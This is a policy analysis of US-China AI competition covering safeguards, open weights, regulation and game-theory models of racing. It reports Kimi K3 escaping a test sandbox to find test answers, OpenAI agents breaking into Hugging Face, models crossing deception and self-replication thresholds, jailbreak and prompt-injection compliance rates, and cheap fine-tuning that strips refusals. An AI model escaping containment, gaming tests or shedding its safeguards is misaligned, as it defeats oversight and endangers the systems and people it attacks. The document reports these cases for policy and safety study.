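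A few weeks after OpenAI's models attacked another company for days, a Chinese model did something similar on a much smaller scale. During cybersecurity tests in Britain, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of its test environment and reached the internet through a configuration error. It was looking for a test's answers, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The entry in the OECD's AI incident database, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), records no direct harm.

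K3's escape supports the expectation that similar methods lead to similar failures, because a Chinese model given a hard test also looked for a way around it. Two incidents are too few to show whose models fail more often, and we can compare only incidents that became public. If the usual lag of four to eight months holds, Chinese developers will have models as capable as OpenAI's July research model between November 2026 and March 2027, or somewhat later because OpenAI had not released that model. They will be able to learn from METR's account.

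The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suspects that the Chinese Communist Party worries more about an American laboratory rushing out an uncontrollable model than about a Chinese company doing so. It also says that losing control of Chinese models may be less likely than losing control of American ones. If that is right, American companies could reduce most of the current risk of losing control without China, at least until Chinese models catch up.

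### What outside testers have found

Outside tests have mostly found Chinese models less capable than the best American ones at dangerous tasks, and less likely to refuse them. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

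Researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University, Imperial College London and five other institutions later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written digest of their study, reports that K2.5 was about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused fewer requests involving dangerous materials. It also scored higher on misaligned behaviour and on cooperation with people trying to misuse it. In about ten hours, and with less than $500 of computing, one tester retrained the model so that its refusal rate fell from 100% to 5% while it kept its main abilities. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so the findings call for some caution, but anyone with the published weights can repeat the experiment.

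The joint British and American test of K3 in July 2026 found the same combination of lower ability and weak safeguards. The main exercise was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable American models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, and the attacker was not penalized for setting off alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

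The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, to measure their maximum ability. The public versions have safeguards that would block much of this work. The comparison therefore understates K3's relative usefulness to a criminal, who can use K3's full ability but would have to get past Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards to use the full ability of the American models.

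Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, found the gap narrowing on long hacking tasks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on its CyScenarioBench. Closed American models began solving some of the tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so in the summer, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The strongest closed models were still clearly better on the hardest tasks.

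The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as one possible reason. A model trained on another model's answers would gain little hacking skill if that other model refused to answer hacking questions. If this happened, the safeguards on American models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to the models trained on their answers.

Openness seems to matter at least as much as nationality. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 on CVE-Bench and 40.0 on Cybench, two hacking benchmarks, when CAISI tested it. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, scored 42.2 and 49.5, while its closed model, GPT-5, scored 65.6 and 73.5. At that time an American company had already published weights about as useful for hacking as Moonshot's, so an agreement on open weights would have to bind American companies too.

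Chinese institutions also test for these risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. Its 2025 report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception, and models copying themselves. No model crossed a red line or the yellow line for hacking, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow lines for deception or self-replication.

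The February 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* used harder hacking scenarios and added tests of how agents change as they expand their own memory and tools. It covered five areas and left out biological and chemical weapons. The reassuring result on hacking came a year before K3 finished a simulated network attack, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But the work shows that a leading Chinese institute takes loss of control seriously enough to test for it.

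### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch how people use it, close an abuser's account or make everyone install a correction. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes its own models. It recommends that developers deciding when to publish treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because testers must assume that a skilled attacker will remove the safeguards.

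The assumption is reasonable, since current safeguards are easy to remove. Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves the underlying ability in place, and a small number of harmful examples can undo the training. Methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model have failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. The most durable defence available is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, because an attacker can't restore an ability the model never learned. Even then, someone can supply the missing information when using the model.

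Running or retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from frontier open weights to come mostly from well-resourced attackers. These requirements offer less protection if one capable team strips the safeguards and publishes the result. Open weights also let defenders inspect their own software without depending on a few American companies. And if a model only does what other cheap tools already do, publishing it adds little danger.

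Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk more than selling access to a closed model does. So the claim that open weights cannot be recalled supports including China in an agreement against misuse much more than in one against loss of control.

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because of cybersecurity risks. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then opened it to more users, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes that restriction as permanent and Z.ai's as temporary. A delay gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses, but attackers can use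 the same skills once it ends.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 23 October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the late stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The model's hacking ability rose steadily as Moonshot added more post-training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks among the exercises. Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, but this is only partly right, since someone must have included the security tasks.

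Moonshot removed the security-related material at both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. To solve a task, the model had to take control of the program within three attempts. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the version for release solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%.

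The cuts are good evidence that a leading Chinese developer will give up some capability for safety without a treaty. Moonshot stated a principle, "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and published a comparison that other developers rarely provide. It had behaved differently on 27 July, when it published K3's weights four days after the British and American institutes reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting attacks.

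It's hard to say why Moonshot curbed its model's hacking ability. Washington had accused the company of copying Anthropic's model and was considering sanctions. A week before the K3.1 Pro announcement, the Chinese government proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot may have wanted to show either government that it could regulate itself. The cuts also did it little commercial harm, as K3.1 Pro still scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of programming agents.

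By Moonshot's figures, its safety cuts had a limited effect. Without them, the new model would have improved on K3 by about 57 points. The cuts removed 9.5 of those, or about a sixth. The new model was still more than twice as successful at this kind of hacking as K3, which Moonshot had published three months earlier without such cuts.

Even the 9.5-point drop is uncertain. Moonshot's percentages exactly match 19, 17 and 7 successes out of 21. If the test had only 21 tasks, the model completed two fewer after the cuts, which could easily be chance. The percentages would also fit a test with two or three times as many tasks, which would make the result somewhat firmer.

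K3.1 Pro's 81% score on Moonshot's test does not mean that it could break into four out of five real systems. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but when the British and American institutes tested it on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that covers part of the Chrome browser, it never took full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks. Moonshot's test is probably easier, partly because the model gets the program's source code and a hint.

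Moonshot also reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, solved 85.7% of the tasks. Moonshot's restraint would not hinder anyone who could download DeepSeek's model instead. Voluntary measures commonly have this weakness, and a rule that bound every Chinese developer would fix it, whether it came from Beijing or a treaty.

Moonshot's principle is also relative to its competitors' models. The company justified the release partly by saying that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been on sale for at least three months. As American models get better at hacking, Moonshot can publish models that are better at hacking without breaking its principle. If American companies stopped at some level, the principle would hold Moonshot near that level for as long as the company chose to follow it.

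### Pledges and laws

Chinese companies made their main collective pledge in December 2024, when 17 of them, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. They promised to test their own models for severe dangers by attacking them, to be open about the models' abilities and limits, and to set up internal security bodies. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that the text closely resembled the commitments that leading Western companies had made in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments.

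The Chinese pledge covers data security in more detail than the Seoul text and includes a line on open-source models. It lacks the Seoul text's central promise, in which companies agreed to define unacceptable levels of risk and decide in advance what to do if they reached them. Singer suspects the Chinese government did not want to look restrictive while it was encouraging AI to help the economy.

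Such a pledge may matter more in China than elsewhere. The think tank that announced this one belongs to the industry ministry, and an industry alliance under the ministry's guidance led the work. The alliance's recommendations from 2019 and 2020 became the basis of binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

Chinese law already requires developers to register their models and submit them for testing, though Sheehan notes that the early rules were about controlling information. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. One would expect this if the rules had mainly led developers to meet political requirements at home rather than make their models safe. Regulators have since added rules on labelling AI-generated content and on companion chatbots, and are developing safeguards for AI agents.

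American rules put more weight on incidents and less on approval before release:

| Rule | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| China's registration system | Registration and testing of models | Binding |
| China's TC260 framework, from a national standards committee | Special treatment of models near 10²⁶ FLOP; rapid reporting of serious incidents | Guidance |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents, including stolen weights and loss of control | Binding |
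| New York's RAISE Act | Notice of incidents within about 72 hours | Binding |
| Illinois' SB0315 | Independent audits of frontier models from January 2028 | Binding from January 2027 |
| US federal framework, June 2026 | Up to 30 days of government access before release | Voluntary |

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a GCSP opinion piece, describes this as a growing agreement between the two countries about what to test for and report. That is a fair reading of the documents, but they differ considerably in who must obey them. Kimi K2.5 would also fall well below the Chinese threshold, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute.

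The voluntary American framework is stricter than it looks. The Center for American Progress calls it a secret licensing system. The US government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. But the framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, after American technology companies objected to restrictions on them. A Chinese open-weight model can therefore reach American users with less federal scrutiny than an American model, and the United States could change that without a treaty.

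### Budgets and safety work

The evidence that low budgets lead Chinese developers to do less safety work is thin. It consists mostly of general facts about money, staff and chips, which don't measure how many safety tests the companies ran. DeepSeek has had a small fraction of Anthropic's staff, and so presumably fewer people working on safety. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and concentrated on efficiency instead, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Extensive safety tests also use chips, so a company short of chips has a reason to run fewer.

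A lack of money could explain the weak safeguards on DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, but so could other factors. Sheehan points out that technical research on frontier safety has a longer history in the United States than in China, which would leave Chinese companies short of experience even if they had the money. They may also see less point in expensive safeguards that anyone can remove once the weights are public.

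Some of the most useful measures are cheap. Moonshot's cuts mostly involved leaving material out, and Z.ai lost time more than money through its delay. Outsiders can also do part of the work on an open model, as British and American government testers did for K3 at no charge to Moonshot. A large budget doesn't guarantee control either, as OpenAI found in July.

The time a company spends testing a finished model before release would be a better measure than its total spending. Anthropic's staff may have had the model behind Fable 5 for months before the public did. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model and K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after, but it has not said how long it tested either model before announcing it.

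## Whether a trailing country has reason to race: two game-theory models

Moonshot and Z.ai chose their own safety measures and gave up little by adopting them. A binding agreement would require much more of China. Its government would have to hold back developers that were still catching up and trust that American developers were holding back too. Whether it would agree and comply depends partly on what a trailing country can gain by continuing development.

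One way to work out whether a trailing country has reason to race is game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own.

The usual argument that countries will race treats their choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe this argument in *Against racing to AGI* in order to criticize it. Two countries each decide whether to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. If neither races, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing scores higher whatever the other country does, so both race and end up with 2 points instead of 3. On this view, if the United States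 held back, China could race alone and get 4.

The points only rank the outcomes, and people dispute that ranking. Two models published in 2026 replace it with explicit assumptions about risk, and they give quite different results for a country that is behind.

### A race that somebody wins

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states competing to build superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every economically relevant field. Each state chooses once whether to race with ordinary precautions or pause for safety. One of them then wins. If the winner raced, there is a 15% risk that it loses control of its system, which is ruinous for both countries. There is no such risk if it paused. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on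 this scale.

Four variables determine what each state does:

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability gap, Δ | The leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth, which raises its chance of winning |
| Winner's advantage, W | From 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing |
| Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C | How bad a loss of control would be, measured against the value of a safe win. It can be greater than 1 |
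| Technological uncertainty, σ | The higher it is, the less the gap decides who wins |

Racing is faster as well as riskier. When one state races and the other pauses, racing multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ is 0.1. Each state weighs that gain against the 15% risk, and four patterns can result.

In "Safe Harmony", both states pause because the possible catastrophe outweighs anything they could win. In "Preemption", both race because each fears the other's victory more than an accident. In "Trust", each state wants to do whatever the other does, so both might pause or both might race, and diplomacy can influence which happens.

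The remaining pattern, "Subversion", matters most for China. The leader pauses and the trailing state races. The leader will probably win without racing, so racing would add a lot of risk and little advantage. But its pause gives the trailing state a chance it would not otherwise have. American opponents of a slowdown fear this situation, and in this model it can be a stable outcome between two rational governments.

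### When the trailing state would race

Suppose the leader pauses, and the trailing state has a 0.1 chance of winning if it also pauses and a 0.3 chance if it races. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of China's chances. Let W be 1, so that losing is worth nothing.

The trailing state's expected payoff is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 if it pauses and 0.3 × (0.85 − 0.15C) if it races, because a win has an 85% chance of being safe, which is worth 1, and a 15% chance of being ruinous, which is worth −C. Racing is worth 0.165 if C is 2, so the state races, but only 0.075 if C is 4, so it pauses. The two choices are equal when C is about 3.4.

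For any W, the trailing state races when

C < (W / 0.15) × (1 − p/q) − 1

where p is its chance of winning if it pauses and q its chance if it races. At W = 0.7 the limit falls to about 2.1. The appendix to the paper derives q from the gap and the uncertainty instead of assuming it. At σ = 0.1, a state with a 0.1 chance when both pause has a 0.33 chance when it alone races, which moves the two limits to about 3.7 and 2.3.

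The same chances also determine when the leader would pause against a rival that races:

| Outcome | Value of C when W = 1 | Value of C when W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below about 0.6 | Below about 0.1 |
| Leader pauses, trailing state races | 0.6 to 3.4 | 0.1 to 2.1 |
| Both pause | Above 3.4 | Above 2.1 |

The Trust pattern appears when the two states are close, but not at this gap. When the gap is zero, σ = 0.1 and W = 1, it occurs for C from about 1.6 to 8.9.

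A value of 3.4 means that losing control would be worse than total defeat by 3.4 times as much as a safe victory would be better than it. A government that equated loss of control with human extinction would probably put C far higher and pause. One that saw it as a very expensive accident might put C at 1 or 2 and race.

Falling further behind does not discourage the trailing state from racing. In the appendix's formula, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the limit on C is about 1.6 when the two states are level, 3.7 in the example above, and close to 4.2 when the trailing state has almost no chance of winning. A state with little chance of winning also has little chance of causing the catastrophe, so its expected gain and expected loss shrink together. The model subtracts nothing for the effort of racing, so even a tiny expected gain is enough reason to race.

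A pause by the leader still reduces the danger, even if the other state races. If both states race, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If only the trailing state races, catastrophe happens only if it wins and then loses control, a probability of 0.3 × 0.15, or 4.5%. On these numbers, an American pause without China would remove more than two-thirds of the risk. This assumes that the first system ends the race. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a losing country might still build its own superintelligence, and each later system would add risk.

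The size of W is also debatable. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, from the Asia Society, points out that competitors would copy any breakthrough and that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. If winning brings only a short lead, W is small. In the illustration, a trailing state has no reason to race if W is below about 0.23, even if it counts no extra harm from losing control.

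Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite the open letters of 2023, the Bletchley summit, the new AI safety institutes, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. This is reasonable evidence about Western opinion, but whether China would race depends on what its leaders believe, which the poll did not measure.

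The model also has each state choose only once, so neither can see the other cheat and respond. Each government acts as a single decision-maker, without elections or rival ministries. The word "pause" is misleading, because in the model it means developing superintelligence with full precautions, and a state that pauses can still win. One country or the other always builds it, so no outcome matches a moratorium in which neither does. For the same reason, σ measures uncertainty about who would win but not about whether anyone could build such a system, although the paper describes it as both.

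### A race without a finish line

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms in a competition that never ends. Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in a footnote that the results "might also apply to US-China AI competition".

Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing alignment research and institutional readiness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the stronger firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

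A firm's profit is e^(αA − βA′), where A is its own capability and A′ its rival's. Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. With α = 2 and β = 1, a 0.1 increase in a firm's capability raises its profit by 22% and cuts its rival's by about 10%.

In what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing profile, the firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may wait, either by pausing above the threshold or by slowing to the threshold's speed once it is there. When the firms are level, both keep to the threshold. The follower's racing adds no risk in the model, because risk depends only on the stronger firm. If the leader is already far above the threshold, it keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

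This arrangement is an equilibrium only if the danger is great enough. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as unattractive as the real, changing risk does. The condition for pacing is

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Racing adds 1 − g more units of capability per unit of time than pacing does. When both firms race, each unit is worth α − β to each firm. If the hazard is lower than the resulting gain, a firm does better by racing forever, whatever its rival does, and no promise to pace can hold.

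With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, pacing by both firms is an equilibrium when the hazard is at least 0.5. Racing by both also remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes (1 − g)α, which is 1.0 here, because a firm that slows down alone gives up the full α. Below 0.5 only racing is possible, between 0.5 and 1.0 either can happen, and above 1.0 only pacing remains of the two.

One of the paper's examples uses a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. For two firms level at the threshold, pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 per unit of current profit and racing forever is worth 1/(0.9 + 2) = 0.345, so both would prefer to pace. But a slightly stronger leader facing a rival determined to race gets 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race. Whether the firms pace therefore depends on what each expects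 the other to do after catching up.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see how capable the other is. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new AI models stay hidden for a fixed period before release, which lets a firm break away and build a lead before its rival finds out. Pacing then fails at low hazard however short the delay, can survive any delay at high hazard, and in between holds only if the delay is shorter than some limit.

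Under their formula, if the hazard jumps straight to 0.9 as soon as a firm passes the threshold and the other numbers stay as before, pacing survives a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time. In that time a cheating firm could gain 0.3 units of extra capability, which would raise its profits by about 84%. If the hazard is 0.55, the longest tolerable delay falls to 0.04 units. The time units do not correspond to months, so these figures show only how quickly the tolerable delay shrinks as the hazard falls towards the lower limit.

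Real companies hide their progress for a while, as Anthropic may have done with the model behind Fable 5. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could work inside companies and report on unreleased models. China and the United States would find that harder to accept than two companies in the same country would, since the evaluators would be examining a rival state's most valuable technology.

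Several other things change if the firms represent countries. A firm in the model cares about a disaster only because it would lose its own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society, and a government would count at least the harm to its own people. But both firms in the model have the same top speed, so a follower always closes the gap on a leader that pauses. Chinese developers have less compute and might take much longer to catch up.

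In the model, AI systems behind the frontier also pose no risk, so it represents loss of control much better than misuse of a follower's published weights.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a trailing country races to overtake the leader and win, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it races to draw level and then has its own reason to stop. American restraint looks dangerous if the first model fits China and promising if the second does. But even in the second model the follower stops only once it has caught up, whereas a treaty that froze both countries where they stood would require China to stop while still behind.

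### How cheap development changes the incentives

Neither game-theory model includes the cost of racing, although money is one of the main differences between American and Chinese developers. DeepSeek reported that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of the cost of the earlier model it was built on, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026).

In the worked example with W = 1 and C = 2, racing was worth 0.165 to the trailing state and pausing 0.1, so the state would still race if racing cost less than 0.065, or 6.5% of the value of a safe win. If the winner really took everything, no training budget would come close to that much. With W = 0.7, the difference is only 0.005, so quite a small cost would make the state pause. Being able to race cheaply therefore matters most when winning is worth relatively little. In that case, a country that had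 to pay American prices might drop out, while one that could follow cheaply would stay in.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, does include development costs. It models a pause agreement between a leader and a follower who can each cheat in secret. In the baseline, an agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, with 0.9 coming from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the money saved by not racing. A country with lower racing costs saves less by stopping.

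The effect can be large enough to break the agreement. Gan's countries pay for monitoring, and an agreement works only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains. In the baseline, deterring the follower takes monitoring that detects cheating at a rate of 0.032 a month, and both countries would pay for a rate of up to 0.056. If the follower's racing cost falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, its gain from the agreement falls to 1.2. Deterring it then takes a rate of 0.051, but it would pay for only 0.044. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of them, so the exact breaking point means little. The direction is more reliable, because a country saves less by not racing when racing costs less.

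Followers' cheap models also take over ordinary work, so the leader can charge high prices only for what those models cannot yet do. One investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and leave perhaps 5% to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A leader in that position has to keep improving its models to keep its income, so a pause would be very expensive.

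In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, fiercer competition of this kind raises both α and β. If both rise by 0.5, the difference between them stays the same, so the two firms find pacing together as attractive as before. But each would trust the other less, because racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 1.25 instead of 1.0, and the longest delay that pacing can survive at a hazard of 0.9 falls from 0.61 to 0.29.

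The evidence that cheap models have hurt the leaders is weak. Cloutier and colleagues describe a widespread fear that open models will destroy the leading companies' profit margins, but are less worried themselves. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* found that people used more of both open and closed models after R1's release, and that demand for compute did not fall. It compares open models to open-source software, which established companies mostly learned to make money from. Kimi K3 is priced close to American models, which is another reason to doubt that cheap models are hurting the leaders.

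Easy copying could even slow the leaders by reducing the reward for being first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies in one country moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The companies take 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule on research. Most of the difference comes from the commercial prize for arriving early. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, the prize would no longer reward speed, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule.

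The real industry is far from that. Chinese developers publish weights after finishing a model, and the leading American companies publish much less. Any delay gives the leader some time to profit from its lead. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals. This omission is serious here because a country might slow its own companies this way while giving all their knowledge to another country's companies.

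The trailing country may also gain little from taking the lead, because it could no longer draw on the leader's discoveries. In Gan's calibration of the two-country model, those discoveries initially account for about four-fifths of the follower's progress, so the follower would lose most of its speed once it caught up. Gan derived that share from assumed figures for the size of the gap and the time needed to close it, not from data on Chinese companies.

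China's strategy seems consistent with not needing to lead. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a study from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a Chinese view that countries win at AI through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than through a single breakthrough model. The study does not settle whether China prefers this approach or adopted it because of a chip shortage. A country that prefers to follow would have little reason to break an agreement, but one that follows only because it lacks chips might try to lead once it had enough.

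Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly finds that Chinese companies talk less about AGI as a turning point in history and compete in other ways. It names two exceptions, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu. They matter because they run two of the companies most likely to reach the frontier.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the payoffs that make racing look sensible. They first lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 points to 1, because there are several ways a race could end in catastrophe, meaning at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. An AI with the wrong goals might take control, or someone might dominate the world using an AI that does what they intend. A country that expected to lose might start a war first. Societies might break down under rapid change, or hand over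 so much to AI systems that people gradually lose control. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what its developers intend would address only the first of these.

Racing also makes safety work less useful. Much of that work tests whether a system is too dangerous to develop further or release, and the results achieve little if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if AI made it easier to find submarines and missile launchers, a nuclear power might fear losing its ability to retaliate and become quicker to fire.

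They then lower the reward for racing alone from 4 points to 3, because a lead may not bring dominance. A country might need to be many steps ahead to overpower a rival that also has advanced AI. Companies cannot yet stop determined governments from stealing their models, so a rival could catch up by theft. It could also attack the leader's data centres before the lead became decisive. These are arguments for a smaller W, and they apply equally to a Chinese or an American lead.

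Under the revised payoffs, each country gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and its rival gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. If the other country holds back, racing and holding back both yield 3, but if the other country races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. A cautious government looking only at these numbers would still race, since racing never leaves it worse off than holding back. To break the tie, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on the further benefits of cooperation, such as shared safety research, and on the claim that one country's choice influences the other's.

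That claim is central to their case. A country that races convinces its rival that it must race too, while a country that holds back can still use deterrence or negotiation. They say they take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race regardless, because they think no such rival exists. Their argument therefore does not refute the Subversion outcome, in which the trailing state races because the leader has paused. It does suggest that this outcome should be rarer than a model with fixed payoffs and a single choice implies, since a paused leader could threaten sanctions or resume development.

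In 2025 they also argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their model weights, which a country seeking a decisive advantage would be unlikely to allow. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly argue that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but might feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

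These papers are less independent than they look. Leonard Dung co-wrote both of them as well as Roussel and colleagues' paper, and two of Dung's co-authors on that third paper work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. The papers' evidence about China comes mostly from what its government and companies say and do in public. A trailing country would behave in much the same way whether it meant only to keep up or to win, so China's conduct so far is weak evidence about what it would do after catching up.

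## Democracies first: Dario Amodei's plan and chip controls

Nobody can be sure that China would stop after catching up, so one option is to keep it behind until it agrees to limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a plan along these lines in September 2026. Developers in the United States and other democracies would slow down first, chip controls would hold China back, and a wider agreement would come later. Amodei thinks developers can start to slow down before China agrees to limits, but can't go very far until it does.

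### The three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that, since about the summer, AI systems have been speeding up the building of their own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

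Amodei saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. Today's models are worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, companies would keep training models, but they would spend more time making them safe and would let outsiders check the work.

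The plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with almost the same access as its staff. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would have desks, badges and company laptops, and would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks similarly. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI soon followed. The rest of the plan depends on the evaluators because companies are unlikely to slow down together if each suspects the others of cheating. But the blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have so far received less access than promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

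In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei says some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Outside China, American companies build nearly all the most advanced models, so this step would depend mostly on the US government.

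The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A more ambitious agreement might set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei considers a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be hard to verify. The three steps can overlap.

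### A slowdown no longer than the lead

Amodei leaves China until last partly because of verification and partly because he thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous in itself. On the second concern, Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove that limit. It also predicts that advanced AI will shift the military balance, since a government could put a new capability into use within weeks.

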